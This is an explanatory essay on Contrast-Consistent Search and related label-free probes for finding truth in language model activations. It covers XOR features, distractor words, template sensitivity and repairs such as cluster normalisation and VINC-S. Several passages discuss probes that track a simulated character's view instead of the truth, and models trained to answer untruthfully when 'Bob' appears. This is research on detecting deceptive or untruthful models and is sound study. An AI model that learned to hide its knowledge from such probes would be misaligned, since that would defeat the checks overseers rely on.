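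A linear probe cannot compute an XOR from the two conditions alone. Let $x$ be 1 if the answer is "negative" and $y$ be 1 if the word is "Banana", and let the probe's score be $\alpha x + \beta y + c$. The scores for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which need to be high, add up to $\alpha + \beta + 2c$. The scores for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which need to be low, add up to the same number, so no choice of weights puts the first two above a threshold and the other two below it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports this limit in two small Pythia models. At every layer tested, a probe given the scores of two features could compute their XOR only when it was also given the product of those scores.

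CCS can therefore learn the XOR only if the model has already computed it and stores it along a separate direction. Normalisation subtracts each group's mean, which removes the trace of the answer word but leaves the XOR intact. In both the "positive" and "negative" groups, half of the copies end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", so the XOR has the same average in each group.

Shah pointed out that stronger normalisation would not obviously help, because truth depends on the appended answer in the same way as the distractor does. Removing every such combination would also remove the one CCS is supposed to find. Cluster normalisation, a later fix, tries to remove only the distractor.

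### Which combination wins

A simple model, invented here as an illustration, shows how the size of a distractor decides what the probe learns. Take the difference between the normalised activations of the two halves of a pair. Assume that only truth and the distractor affect it:

$$\delta = a\,t\,e_1 + b\,d\,e_2$$

Here $t$ is +1 if "positive" is the right answer and −1 if "negative" is, and $d$ is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The directions $e_1$ and $e_2$ are at right angles, $a$ is the size of the truth effect, and $b$ is the size of the distractor effect. The effect that the word "Banana" has equally on both halves of the contrast pair does not appear, because subtraction cancels it.

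If both values of $t$ and of $d$ are equally common and the two are independent, the variance along a direction at angle $\theta$ from $e_1$ is

$$a^2\cos^2\theta + b^2\sin^2\theta$$

With $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the variance is 9 along $e_1$ and 4 along $e_2$, so PCA on differences selects $e_1$ and classifies every review correctly. If $b$ rises to 4, the variance along $e_2$ rises to 16 and PCA selects the distractor instead. Its accuracy on sentiment drops from 100% to 50%, although the truth effect is unchanged and a supervised probe would still reach 100%.

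CCS behaves differently in this model. With large enough weights, a probe can bring the loss close to zero along either direction, so the loss does not favour the larger effect once training is complete. The starting weights matter instead. Suppose a probe without a constant term starts with weights $u$ on $e_1$ and $v$ on $e_2$. If training proceeds in small steps down the slope of the loss, it strengthens whichever of $|u|a$ and $|v|b$ is larger at the start and weakens the other. When the starting weights come from the same bell curve, the share of probes that end up following truth is

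$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{a}{b}$$

This is 63% for $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, and 41% when $b$ rises to 4. PCA's result switches abruptly, while the share of CCS probes that learn truth rather than the distractor changes gradually.

Two experiments fit this account well. With random words on DBpedia, PCA and k-means found the right answer, while CCS found either the right answer or the word, depending on the seed. The anti-capitalist experiment has the same structure, because Alice's answer is right on half of the texts and so is independent of the truth. If the truth had a slightly larger effect than Alice's answer, PCA should find the truth, and a little under half of the CCS probes should find Alice's answer instead.

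A model with only two features explains the results on film reviews with random words less well. The CCS probes that missed the word did not find the sentiment either, so they must have followed something else. Farquhar and colleagues trained CCS without a penalty on large weights. Roger had found that such a penalty reduces overfitting, so some of the failed probes may have fitted chance patterns in the training data.

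### Whether models represent arbitrary combinations

Marks doubted that a language model would store whether "true" and "banana" occur together, since it seems to gain nothing by it. Shah's evidence at that point was a set of activation plots that he and his colleagues had left out of the paper. He suggested that a model might store two features and their XOR along three directions because it can then compute any yes-no function of the two features with a linear operation, which could help later layers. He thought the pattern might recur in other settings but called this speculation.

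In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks (2024) described experiments that he ran to disprove Shah's claim, but that confirmed it. He used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and 1,500 negations of such statements, and put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest. He then trained supervised linear probes on activations from layer 14 of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, taken at the full stop that ends each statement.

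The probes could identify the speaker, the presence of "not" and the truth of the statement, as well as the XORs of these features. Marks cared most about the XOR of the speaker and "not", because he could think of no natural use for it. A probe can reach 75% accuracy on any XOR by detecting whether at least one of the two conditions holds, since this gives the right answer for three of the four combinations. But his probes were perfect or nearly perfect in every setting he tried, including one where random text was followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed".

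He also centred the activations of the plain and negated statements separately, by subtracting each group's mean. This copies the normalisation step of CCS, with "not" in place of the answer word. Afterwards a linear probe could no longer detect "not", but it could still identify the XOR of "not" and the speaker. So the mechanism Shah proposed for the random-word experiment works in at least one other model.

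The finding does not extend to every model. One commenter tried the XOR of the speaker's name and the sentiment of Amazon reviews on an unnamed internal model and got accuracy no higher than the 75% baseline, but had low confidence in the result. Another reported that Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in its last layer, at one point in its training. When Marks scrambled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, accuracy on the XOR of the speaker and "not" also fell to 75%, so the higher accuracy in the original model must result from what it learned and not simply from passing text through a large network.

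If models stored XORs as prominently as ordinary features, most linear probes should fail outside their training data. For example, a truth probe trained only on Alice's statements would learn both truth and the XOR of truth with the speaker's name, because the two carry the same information in that data. On Bob's statements, the XOR's relationship to truth reverses, so the two contributions would cancel and leave the probe at 50% accuracy.

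Marks found that a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked fine on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements transferred poorly to negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann had seen similarly poor transfer to negations on LLaMA 30b. Some of their probes did worse than chance, possibly because the XOR of truth and "not" was especially prominent in that model.

Ordinary probes mostly still work despite XORs, probably because XORs are only weakly represented. In Marks's data, the presence of "not" dominated the first principal component and the speaker dominated the third, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onward. CCS lacks this protection because contrast pairs and normalisation remove the stronger features. XORs of other features with the answer word remain, and the probe may learn one of them instead of truth.

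Nobody has established why models store XORs. Marks thought the most likely explanation was that they arise by accident, because a model computes many useful features that happen to correlate with two others occurring together, and a probe adds up their faint signals. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) gives an example of how XORs can arise from another task. Newgas trained a small network on 100 yes-no inputs, three of them active at a time, to report for every pair whether both were active. The network had 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs.

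Each neuron in the trained network gives every input one of two weights, one positive and one negative. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. The table shows the approximate outputs of three of them, ignoring interference from other inputs:

| Active inputs | First positive, second negative | First negative, second positive | Both negative | Sum of the first two, minus twice the last |
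|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Second only | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the XOR of the two inputs, up to a scaling factor. The network never had to compute it, yet a linear probe can read it because the four classes contain enough information to compute any yes-no function of two inputs. In a reply to Marks, Newgas added that an XOR needs different probe weights from a plain feature, so probes still tend to learn solutions that work on new data. This demonstration used a toy network, and it is unknown whether language models work the same way.

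A model's number of dimensions also limits how many XORs it can store. In the strongest version of the claim, a model would store the XOR of every combination of its features, including combinations of three or more. A commenter on Marks's post proved that this takes at least $2^{n/2}$ dimensions for $n$ independent features. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so if it has more than 24 such features, it can store only some of their XORs.

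Even XORs of pairs would greatly increase the number of candidates for a search like CCS, whereas Burns had hoped there would be only a few. XORs could also explain some of the original accuracy. Marks had long been surprised that CCS worked on models as small as those in the 2022 paper, given how convoluted the prompts were. He suggested that the XOR of "the review contains *great*" and "the answer is *positive*" would by itself be a good guide to whether the answer is right. A probe that adds up a few such word-level features could classify reviews accurately without using any judgment by the model about truth.

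### How artificial the distractors are

A defender of CCS can object that nobody would append "Banana" to half of a dataset, and Farquhar and colleagues themselves call it heavy-handed. They answer that real data may contain unnoticed patterns, such as some questions beginning with "What" and others with "Why", and that a researcher who misunderstands a subject may build the misunderstanding into the wording of the questions. Tests from 2026 use more realistic distractors.

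The even split between the two words also makes the distractor as strong as possible. If only a tenth of the reviews ended in "Banana", the variance due to the distractor in the simple model above would fall to 36% of its value at an even split, just as the variance due to truth does when one answer is right 90% of the time. Accidental patterns in real data will usually be less evenly spread and less cleanly marked. The experiments therefore show that CCS can follow a distractor, but they give little evidence of how often it does so in ordinary use.

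The experiments with Alice have a different weakness, because her answer is arguably the true one. In the prompt about the anti-capitalist, Alice will not say "Company" and the last sentence is a claim about what she says, so the statement that she picks the wrong topic is true in that story. The prompt about film reviews ends with someone saying "I think it is positive" in a world where everyone copies Alice. A probe that tracked whether the last sentence was true could give Alice's answer in both cases. It would still be wrong for a user who wants to know about the review, but only because the question was poorly specified, whereas following "Banana" has nothing to do with truth on any reading of the prompt.

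Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the probes in the stated-opinion experiment may track whether two words match, rather than an opinion. If the prompt contains "Alice thinks it is positive", the words match when the prompt ends in "positive" and differ when it ends in "negative". A model could detect this without representing Alice as someone with beliefs. The result would then resemble that of the random-word experiment, with "positive" or "negative" earlier in the prompt in place of "Banana" or "Shed".

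The anti-capitalist experiment avoids this problem because the prompt does not give Alice's opinion of the last text. The default prompt also serves as a control, since the probes were accurate on companies when Alice answered honestly. The experiment is therefore the best evidence that CCS can find a simulated character's view instead of the truth, the failure that worried ARC and Burns. But it tested only one model and one character, the effect appeared in just under half of the probes, and the prompt explicitly states what Alice will do next.

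An attempt to find stronger evidence failed. Farquhar and colleagues put together statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping that CCS would recover those beliefs. Instead they got many probes that were inaccurate and inconsistent with one another. They listed five possible reasons:

- The hypothesis was wrong.
- Chinchilla was not capable enough to notice the pattern, which they considered moderately likely.
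- Their code had a bug, also moderately likely.
- The probes had not found any robust direction, which they considered likely.
- The probes did not carry over from the training statements to the statements used to interpret them. This definitely happened, and may have been enough to explain the result.

Most of them still gave the original hypothesis a probability of 90% to 95%, and one gave it 75%, all lower than before the experiment. Their confidence rests mainly on the argument that representing what different people believe helps a model predict human text. One commenter went further and claimed that a model trained only to predict human text, like Chinchilla, contains only simulated people and has no separate knowledge of its own for any method to find. On that view, the experiments with Alice do not show CCS choosing the wrong candidate, because such a model has no right one.

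## Sensitivity to templates and final words

The distractors misled the probes by varying from one question to the next. Wording that is the same in every prompt can't mislead them this way because it doesn't divide the questions into two groups, but it can still change a label-free probe's accuracy.

### Three templates for the same questions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, a dataset of questions that can lead language models to repeat common misconceptions. In each prompt, they gave a question with a right or wrong answer and asked whether the answer was true or false. They then appended "True" or "False" to create the contrast pair.

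The default template added no further text. The professor template began by introducing a Professor Smith, who was told to interpret each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths and answer "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The literal template kept these instructions but left out the professor. TruthfulQA introduced the professor text and found that it improved the answers models generate. Farquhar and colleagues copied it verbatim to test a prompt people might naturally use.

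On Chinchilla, accuracy was lower with the default template than with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. In plots of the activations, true and false answers did not form separate groups with the default template, but separated somewhat with the others. On T5-11B, the methods mostly performed at chance. On T5-FLAN-XXL, k-means did clearly better with the professor template, but the differences were otherwise less systematic than on Chinchilla.

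Farquhar and colleagues published these results as plots without exact values. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) and reported numerical results. They used Mistral-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, and CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false claims that includes many misconceptions.

| Average accuracy (%) | Default | Literal | Professor |
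|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 66 | 73 | 76 |
| PCA on differences | 66 | 79 | 79 |
| Supervised probe | 81 | 81 | 81 |

With the default template, both label-free methods were 15 points below the supervised probe. The literal instructions brought PCA within 2 points of the probe and CCS within 8. Adding the professor raised CCS by another 3 points and didn't change PCA, so most of the improvement came from the instructions. This doesn't rule out simulation, because the instructions alone might lead a model to imitate a careful writer.

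### Whether the instructions are irrelevant

Farquhar and colleagues argued that such instructions are irrelevant to what the model knows, so asking for a literal reading should not change the results if the methods detect knowledge. They also saw no principled way to choose the template that best brings out a model's latent knowledge. In their test, the best template was the one with the highest accuracy, which they needed labels to measure.

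The instructions are still somewhat relevant, however. Suppose a question asks what happens to someone who breaks a mirror. "Seven years of bad luck" is correct only within the superstition. A request to read literally makes it clear which answer is wanted, and a warning about myths may lead the model to process the answer differently. The probe's accuracy could then change because the activations changed, even if the probe worked equally well each time.

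The supervised probe reached 81% accuracy with every template, so Mistral-7B's activations already contained enough information to classify most of the claims with the default prompt. The instructions mainly made that information easier to find without labels. Farquhar and colleagues measured their supervised probe on its training data, so their results can't establish whether the same is true of Chinchilla.

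Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They trained supervised probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France," presented either alone or between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 Meta model, the probe directions for simple facts were almost orthogonal between the two formats.

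Roger's twenty probes showed that orthogonal directions can encode the same information, so the angle between two directions is weak evidence that they encode different things. But when Poulis and colleagues compared several differently worded instructions, the resulting directions were closely aligned, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain the difference. The results were also consistent when they ended the instructed prompt with a full stop instead of a colon, so the change of last token did not cause it either.

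They then took the probes trained on bare statements and tested them on the instructed prompts. Performance on simple facts and their negations fell sharply at some layers. The instructions also improved transfer between tasks, as measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one (0.5 is chance). Probes trained on two-step arithmetic averaged 0.96 on facts about cities with instructions, but transferred weakly without them. Asking the model to judge correctness therefore seems to change what it computes and to make its representations of correctness more similar across tasks.

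This weakens the argument that a knowledge detector should ignore the instructions, but choosing a template is still a problem. The warning about myths helps on TruthfulQA because its developers knew that the questions contained myths. For questions that nobody can answer, people may not know what to warn the model about. The wording of the prompt is therefore another way for human knowledge to enter a method designed to work without it.

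### Words after the answer

CCS takes its input from the last token, which was part of the answer in most of the original experiments. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger reasoned that if CCS finds a general feature of truth, it should also find that feature a few words after the answer. He added the same suffix to every text and measured accuracy at the last layer and eight layers earlier.

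On GPT-J, adding a full stop to the end of the input made no difference. Adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate at the last layer but did not affect the supervised probe. With these two suffixes, CCS was more accurate eight layers before the last than at the last layer, while without them its accuracy was about the same at both. On UnifiedQA, where Roger used the encoder, the suffixes made no difference at either layer.

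Roger speculated that the two models use these layers for different purposes. GPT-J converts the vector from its last layer directly into scores for the possible next tokens. Immediately after an answer, the next token may depend on whether the answer is right, so that information is useful to keep. After "That's right!", the next token may depend much less on whether the answer was right, and the model may discard the information in its final layers. UnifiedQA's encoder passes its activations to a decoder that has yet to produce the answer, so the information is still useful in the encoder's last layer.

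Two results fit this explanation poorly. If GPT-J had discarded the information, the supervised probe should have failed too, and Roger wrote that he did not understand why it didn't. Asking for a mark should also make truth more useful for predicting the next token, unless GPT-J predicts marks without evaluating the answer.

A weaker version of the explanation avoids the first difficulty. The last layer may keep the information, but most of its variation may distinguish likely next tokens. A supervised probe could still find truth there, while a label-free probe would pick up the larger differences. This version also fits the misleading-prefix test, in which CCS lost accuracy on UnifiedQA's decoder but not on its encoder.

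Roger recommended using intermediate layers on GPT models. The original results gave little reason to do so, because CCS was only very slightly more accurate in the middle layers of GPT-J when the text ended with the answer. The middle layers showed a clear advantage only when he changed the ending.

Fixed final words can also help a probe. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) tested transfer from short conversations to longer ones. Ending every conversation with a request to classify it for truth and lies improved accuracy. A request to count its letters also helped, though less, so some of the benefit must come from giving the probe the same final words each time.

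### Why CCS looked stable in 2022

In 2022, Burns and colleagues found that accuracy varied about half as much between templates for CCS as for zero-shot prompting. This does not contradict the later results, because their templates differed in fewer ways. A standard deviation measures only how much accuracy varies among the templates tested. If nearly all of them end with the answer, it does not show how accuracy would change if they ended with something else. It also does not measure how high accuracy is, since a probe that scored 60% with every template would have a standard deviation of zero.

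Normalisation also removes some of the effect of wording. As a simplification, write the activations for template $k$ as

$$\phi_k(x) = c_k + a_k\,t(x)\,u_k + \text{other features}$$

Here $t(x)$ is +1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, $u_k$ is the truth direction, $a_k$ is the size of the truth effect, and $c_k$ is a shift that the template adds to every text. Farquhar and colleagues followed the original procedure and normalised each template separately. This removes $c_k$, so two templates that differ only in this shift will give the same accuracy. But normalisation does not make truth more prominent relative to other features when $a_k$ is small, and it doesn't realign $u_k$ when the direction changes. The results on CommonClaim suggest that instructions can change the prominence of truth, and the results of Poulis and colleagues suggest that instructions can change its direction.

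Farquhar and colleagues saw no major difference in accuracy between training on one template and training on several, although several might be expected to help because the probe must find a direction that works for all of them. A single template was slightly worse for Chinchilla on BoolQ but slightly better on film reviews, where results also varied less between runs.

### Rewording in newer models

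Later studies have tested truth probes, mostly supervised ones, on a wider range of changes. Results from supervised probes show whether a linear direction for truth carries over to new wording, but not whether a label-free method would find that direction.

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* found better transfer in more capable models. Probes trained on plain statements transferred to negated ones on none of six topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success, which is a low standard.

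Probes on Llama-3.1-8B also transferred from simple statements to statements joined by "and" or "or", though on three topics they did noticeably worse with "or". The probes also worked on exam questions, and changing three of the five worked examples from right to wrong had almost no effect.

In another test, the model generated answers to trivia questions, and 55.3% of them were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. The probe had learned something that applied to a new format, but these figures imply that it accepted about 65% of the wrong answers along with about 93% of the right ones.

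The choice of layer complicates comparisons between models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Poulis and colleagues found that probes from early layers often reversed their answers on negated statements, while probes from middle layers handled them well. At layer 12, a direction that reverses under negation explained about as much of the truth-related variation as one that does not. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* used layer 12 for its Llama-3.1-8B tests, so some of the failures it reported may be due to the layer rather than the model's ability.

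Poulis and colleagues found that probes did not always transfer well, even at layer 25. A probe trained on counting statements about two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, although a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. The model represented the correctness of both kinds of statement, but along different directions.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained new probes on every altered version of a dataset, which separated changes in the activations from failures of the probes to transfer. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered words, negated statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the text less accurately.

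Across ten models, probes generally became less accurate as perplexity rose. On Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements but did worse on less predictable versions. The decline was about as steep on exam questions the model answered correctly as on all the exam questions. Translation lowered accuracy even though it did not measurably raise perplexity. Negation did not affect the non-linear probe once that probe was trained on the negated statements, which suggests that earlier failures on negation came from the trained probes and not from missing information.

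In these results, larger models were not always steadier. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study, had the steepest decline, while the much smaller Gemma-3 4B had almost none. When Haller and colleagues instead asked the Llama models whether each statement was true, the larger ones were slightly more robust. Some of the 70B model's decline may therefore come from the probes, which have more weights to fit when the activation vectors are longer.

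The alterations were also mostly artificial. Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases, because it is hard to generate unusual wording automatically without changing the meaning. Their evidence that activations depend on wording is therefore strongest for text that ordinary users would rarely write. None of these studies tested a model with more than 70 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the largest models of 2026 represent truth more consistently.

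## Attempts to repair the method

In a forum reply, Burns called CCS "more of a prototype" than something ready for practical use, and said he would like a better confidence term and more consistency conditions. Since 2023, several groups have tried to repair specific faults in the method.

### Choosing the sign without labels

Burns and colleagues used test labels to decide which side of the probe meant "true", but described an alternative in an appendix. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" on one side and "Penguins can fly" on the other. If the probe tracks truth, exactly one of the statements is true, so joining them with "and" gives a false sentence and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The side where the "and" sentence falls must then be the false side. This works only if the model can evaluate compound sentences.

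*Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, a workshop paper by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), used the logic of "and" to make CCS fully unsupervised. Results from the forum post *CCS on compound sentences* help show when this should work. The post tested CCS on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, using TruthfulQA answers both singly and joined in pairs. The CCS probes in the table were trained only on single answers.

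| Accuracy (%) | Single answers | Joined by "and" | Joined by "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, CCS | 75.9 | 74.8 | 63.8 |
| Llama 2, random probe | 60.2 | 58.4 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3, CCS | 75.9 | 75.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3, random probe | 65.4 | 57.3 | 55.1 |

Supervised probes trained on each kind of sentence reached at least 96.9%, so the activations contained the answers even for "or". The post suggests that "or" did badly because it can mean either "at least one" or "exactly one".

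The sign is a single bit, so the probe only needs to classify compound sentences correctly more than half the time. Suppose it classifies 76% of single statements and 75% of "and" sentences correctly, with independent errors. If we join pairs of statements that the probe puts on opposite sides, about 82% of the resulting "and" sentences are actually false, and the probe should put about 66% of all the resulting sentences on the false side. A few hundred such sentences would easily be enough to distinguish 66% from 50%.

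However, this assumes that the probe's "true" side is the same for single and compound sentences, and the table may not show whether it is. Random probes average 50% accuracy unless labels are used to choose their sign, and here they averaged more. If labels were also used to choose the sign for CCS, separately for each kind of sentence, the table would not show a reversal between the two kinds.

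A few trusted labels would also determine which side of the probe means "true". If a probe is right 76% of the time, a majority vote over 25 labelled questions gives the correct sign more than 99% of the time, provided that the probe doesn't reverse on harder questions. Compound sentences also cannot show whether the probe has found truth or common belief. People who accept one statement and reject another usually reject the two joined by "and", so if the probe had found common belief, the test would pick out the "believed" side without exposing the error.

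*CCS on compound sentences* also proposes putting this logic into the loss, though it does not test the idea. The extra term for two statements $x_1$ and $x_2$ would be

$$L_{\text{and}} = \left[p(x_1 \text{ and } x_2) - p(x_1)\,p(x_2)\right]^2$$

This term gives a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything a penalty of $(0.5 - 0.25)^2 = 0.0625$, so it discourages the trivial solution that the confidence term was meant to prevent. Burns at first doubted that such conditions could replace the confidence term, then decided that they had a reasonable chance. The new term would also determine the probe's sign. For one true and one false statement, a perfect probe has a penalty of 0. The reversed probe outputs 1 for the compound statement, but the product of its outputs for the two separate statements is 0, so its penalty is 1.

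Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the two statements are independent or the probe assigns each a probability of 0 or 1. If a statement and its negation each have probability 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the correct value is 0 because they cannot both be true. The term also doesn't solve the main problem of Theorem 1. Any set of yes-no answers to unrelated questions can be extended to compound sentences without contradiction, so a thousand such questions would still have $2^{1000}$ solutions with zero loss.

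### Autoregressive models

Bashkansky and colleagues also investigated why CCS does poorly on autoregressive models. They improved its accuracy on these models by replicating work by Belrose and Mallen, and they studied the effect of adding several worked examples to the prompt.

They also compared CCS with early-exit baselines. Early exit applies the model's final step to the activations at an intermediate layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. This comparison controls for the choice of layer, since CCS can use middle layers while zero-shot prompting uses the last one. If early exit does as well as CCS, the advantage of CCS over the model's output comes from the layer and not from the probe.

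In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) tested several label-free losses on GPT-Neo, an autoregressive model, using five of the original datasets. CCS averaged 55.1% accuracy, slightly less than a random probe at 56.0%, while a supervised probe reached 75.8%. On news topics, the supervised probe scored 95% but no label-free method exceeded 55%, so changing the loss did not help to find information that the model contained.

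### Changing the loss

Fry and colleagues began with how a CCS probe makes its decisions. The probe answers "yes" when the average of $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when $p^+ > p^-$. Since the sigmoid function always rises, this is the same as

$$\theta^\top\tilde\phi(x^+) + b > \theta^\top\tilde\phi(x^-) + b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \theta^\top\left[\tilde\phi(x^+) - \tilde\phi(x^-)\right] > 0$$

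The constant $b$ cancels, so CCS divides the pairs at zero, just as PCA on differences does. This rules out Emmons's suggestion that CCS owes its small lead over PCA to a movable boundary, although $b$ can still affect which direction training finds. The derivation also shows that true and false texts need not form two separate groups, as long as the true half of each pair scores higher than the false half.

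The sigmoid also explains why CCS and PCA prefer different directions. Scores of 1 and −1 become outputs of 0.73 and 0.27. Scores of 5 and 3 are just as far apart, but become 0.99 and 0.95, because the function is nearly flat at that height. CCS therefore needs the two scores to differ and also to lie on either side of zero. Fry and colleagues turned this into the Midpoint-Displacement loss. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the scores of the two halves along a direction of length 1:

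$$L_{\text{MD}} = -(1-\lambda)\,\overline{(s^+ - s^-)^2} + \lambda\,\overline{(s^+ + s^-)^2}$$

The bars denote averages over all pairs. With $\lambda = 0$, the loss only rewards large differences, as PCA does. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, it mainly requires the two scores to cancel.

When Fry and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to imitate CCS, the best value was always at least 0.9. The resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with CCS directions, compared with 0.78 between separate CCS runs and 0.17 between CCS and PCA. CCS and PCA therefore find different directions even when their accuracy is similar. For the row labelled "best λ" below, Fry and colleagues instead chose the value with the highest accuracy on the labelled training data.

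| Average accuracy (%) | UnifiedQA encoder | UnifiedQA decoder | DeBERTa | GPT-Neo | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 68.6 | 83.1 | 77.4 | 55.1 | 71.1 |
| PCA on differences | 73.8 | 75.3 | 86.1 | 57.4 | 73.1 |
| Midpoint-Displacement, best λ | 74.1 | 81.8 | 87.4 | 59.0 | 75.6 |
| Random probe | 63.6 | 62.9 | 72.9 | 56.0 | 63.9 |
| Supervised probe | 88.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 75.8 | 86.7 |

The new loss beat CCS by 4.5 points on average, but about four fifths of that gain came from three of the twenty combinations of model and dataset. In all three, the chosen $\lambda$ was 0, which meant the labels had only been used to choose PCA over CCS. PCA was better on DeBERTa and CCS on UnifiedQA's decoder, so someone without labels would not know which to use. Fry and colleagues acknowledged that the method depended on labels and suggested that a few labelled examples, or a value of $\lambda$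 that carries over between datasets, might be enough.

Fry and colleagues also found that a probe's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy. On BoolQ, a probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave confident outputs, but only 52.3% of its answers were right. The outputs from a probe on the decoder clustered around 0.5, yet 97.8% of its answers were right. A probe can be accurate without being confident because its answer depends only on which half of the contrast pair gets the higher value. If it always gives 0.51 to the right half and 0.49 to the wrong one, it makes no mistakes, but its loss is 0.24. A probe that always gives both halves the same value can get a lower loss, 0.2. Fry and colleagues recommended against treating the outputs as probabilities.

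This affects the choice between a model's encoder and decoder as well as the interpretation of single answers. In the 2022 experiments, Burns and colleagues made that choice by comparing the two losses. On BoolQ in this experiment, using the same rule would probably mean choosing the confident encoder and losing 45 points of accuracy.

### Agreement across paraphrases

A team at EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to make the probe less dependent on wording. In VINC-S, their successor to CCS, each statement appears in several paraphrases, which should all receive the same score. The name stands for the four parts of the objective, each with its own weight:

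- Variance: the average scores of different statements should be far apart. This plays the part of the confidence term.
- Invariance: the scores of paraphrases of one statement should be close together.
- Negative covariance: when one half of a contrast pair scores high, the other should score low. This is the consistency condition.
- Supervision: if some labels are available, the average scores of true and false statements should be far apart.

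Let $\bar s^+$ and $\bar s^-$ be the scores of the two halves after averaging over paraphrases. VINC-S looks for the direction of length 1 that maximises

$$\alpha\left[\mathrm{Var}(\bar s^+) + \mathrm{Var}(\bar s^-)\right] - \beta V_{\text{para}} - 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar s^+, \bar s^-) + \eta V_{\text{sup}}$$

Here $V_{\text{para}}$ is the variance among paraphrases of the same statement, summed over the two halves, and $V_{\text{sup}}$ is the variance between the average scores of true and false statements. With one wording per statement, equal weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, and no supervision, this becomes PCA on differences.

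Every term is a quadratic function of the direction $w$, so the objective has the form $w^\top A w$ for a single matrix $A$. The best direction is the eigenvector of $A$ with the largest eigenvalue, which a computer can find directly, without random starting weights. The eigenvector's sign is still arbitrary, so the team used labelled examples to choose it.

VINC-S was tested on twelve models trained to answer truthfully when the prompt contains "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contains "Bob". The probes were trained on easy questions in Alice contexts and tested on harder ones in Bob contexts. With a standard format around the paraphrases, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648 averaged over all layers, compared with 0.63 for the supervision term alone and 0.611 for an equal mix of variance and negative covariance.

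The invariance term was at most slightly useful. Negative covariance lowered performance averaged over all layers, while variance mattered more than the team had expected, since they had considered it unprincipled. This is similar to what Schouten and Bloem found for the two terms of the CCS loss. All the differences were small, and the team called the project's empirical side "largely unsuccessful". One weakness of the test is that the probes read activations at the answer token, which the models' special training did not cover.

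The experiment measured transfer to untruthful contexts and harder questions, so it doesn't directly show whether VINC-S makes accuracy less sensitive to the prompt. Even a perfect invariance term would exclude only features that change with the wording. It wouldn't exclude a feature that tracks what most people believe about a statement, because that stays the same when the statement is paraphrased. EleutherAI still thought the idea worth trying again, since more capable models may treat paraphrases more consistently.

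### Removing distractors by clustering

Cluster normalisation, which Laurito and colleagues proposed in 2024, changes the activations before any probe sees them. It has four steps:

1. For each contrast pair, average the activation vectors of the two halves.
2. Group the averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that does not need to know the number of groups in advance.
3. Within each group, normalise the two halves separately by subtracting their means and dividing by their standard deviations.
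4. Train CCS, or run PCA on differences, on the result.

Averaging the two halves of each pair keeps the algorithm from grouping the reviews by sentiment. One half is true and the other false, so the effects of truth and falsehood largely cancel. "Banana" or "Shed" appears in both halves, so its effect remains and the algorithm can still group the reviews by word.

The third step removes the combination of word and answer that misled the original probes and that ordinary normalisation leaves in place. Among "Banana" reviews, this combination is 1 for every "positive" text and 0 for every "negative" one, so subtracting each set's mean reduces it to zero. Truth varies within each set, so the subtraction does not remove it.

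Laurito and colleagues tested the method on Mistral-7B with prompts modelled on the distractor experiments. They used cluster normalisation only in training and normalised the test data in the ordinary way, so that the probe would also work on questions outside the original clusters.

| Accuracy on sentiment (%) | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53 | 56 |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77 | 77 |
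| PCA on differences | 51 | 68 |
| PCA with cluster normalisation | 81 | 69 |
| Supervised probe | 94 | 85 |

In the experiment with random words, cluster normalisation closed 59% of the gap between CCS and the supervised probe, and 70% of the gap for PCA. In the experiment with Alice's opinion, CCS improved by 21 points but PCA by only one. Cluster normalisation also usually improved results on five other models of similar or smaller size. Phi-2 was an exception in the opinion experiment, and Laurito and colleagues thought this might be because it was less capable.

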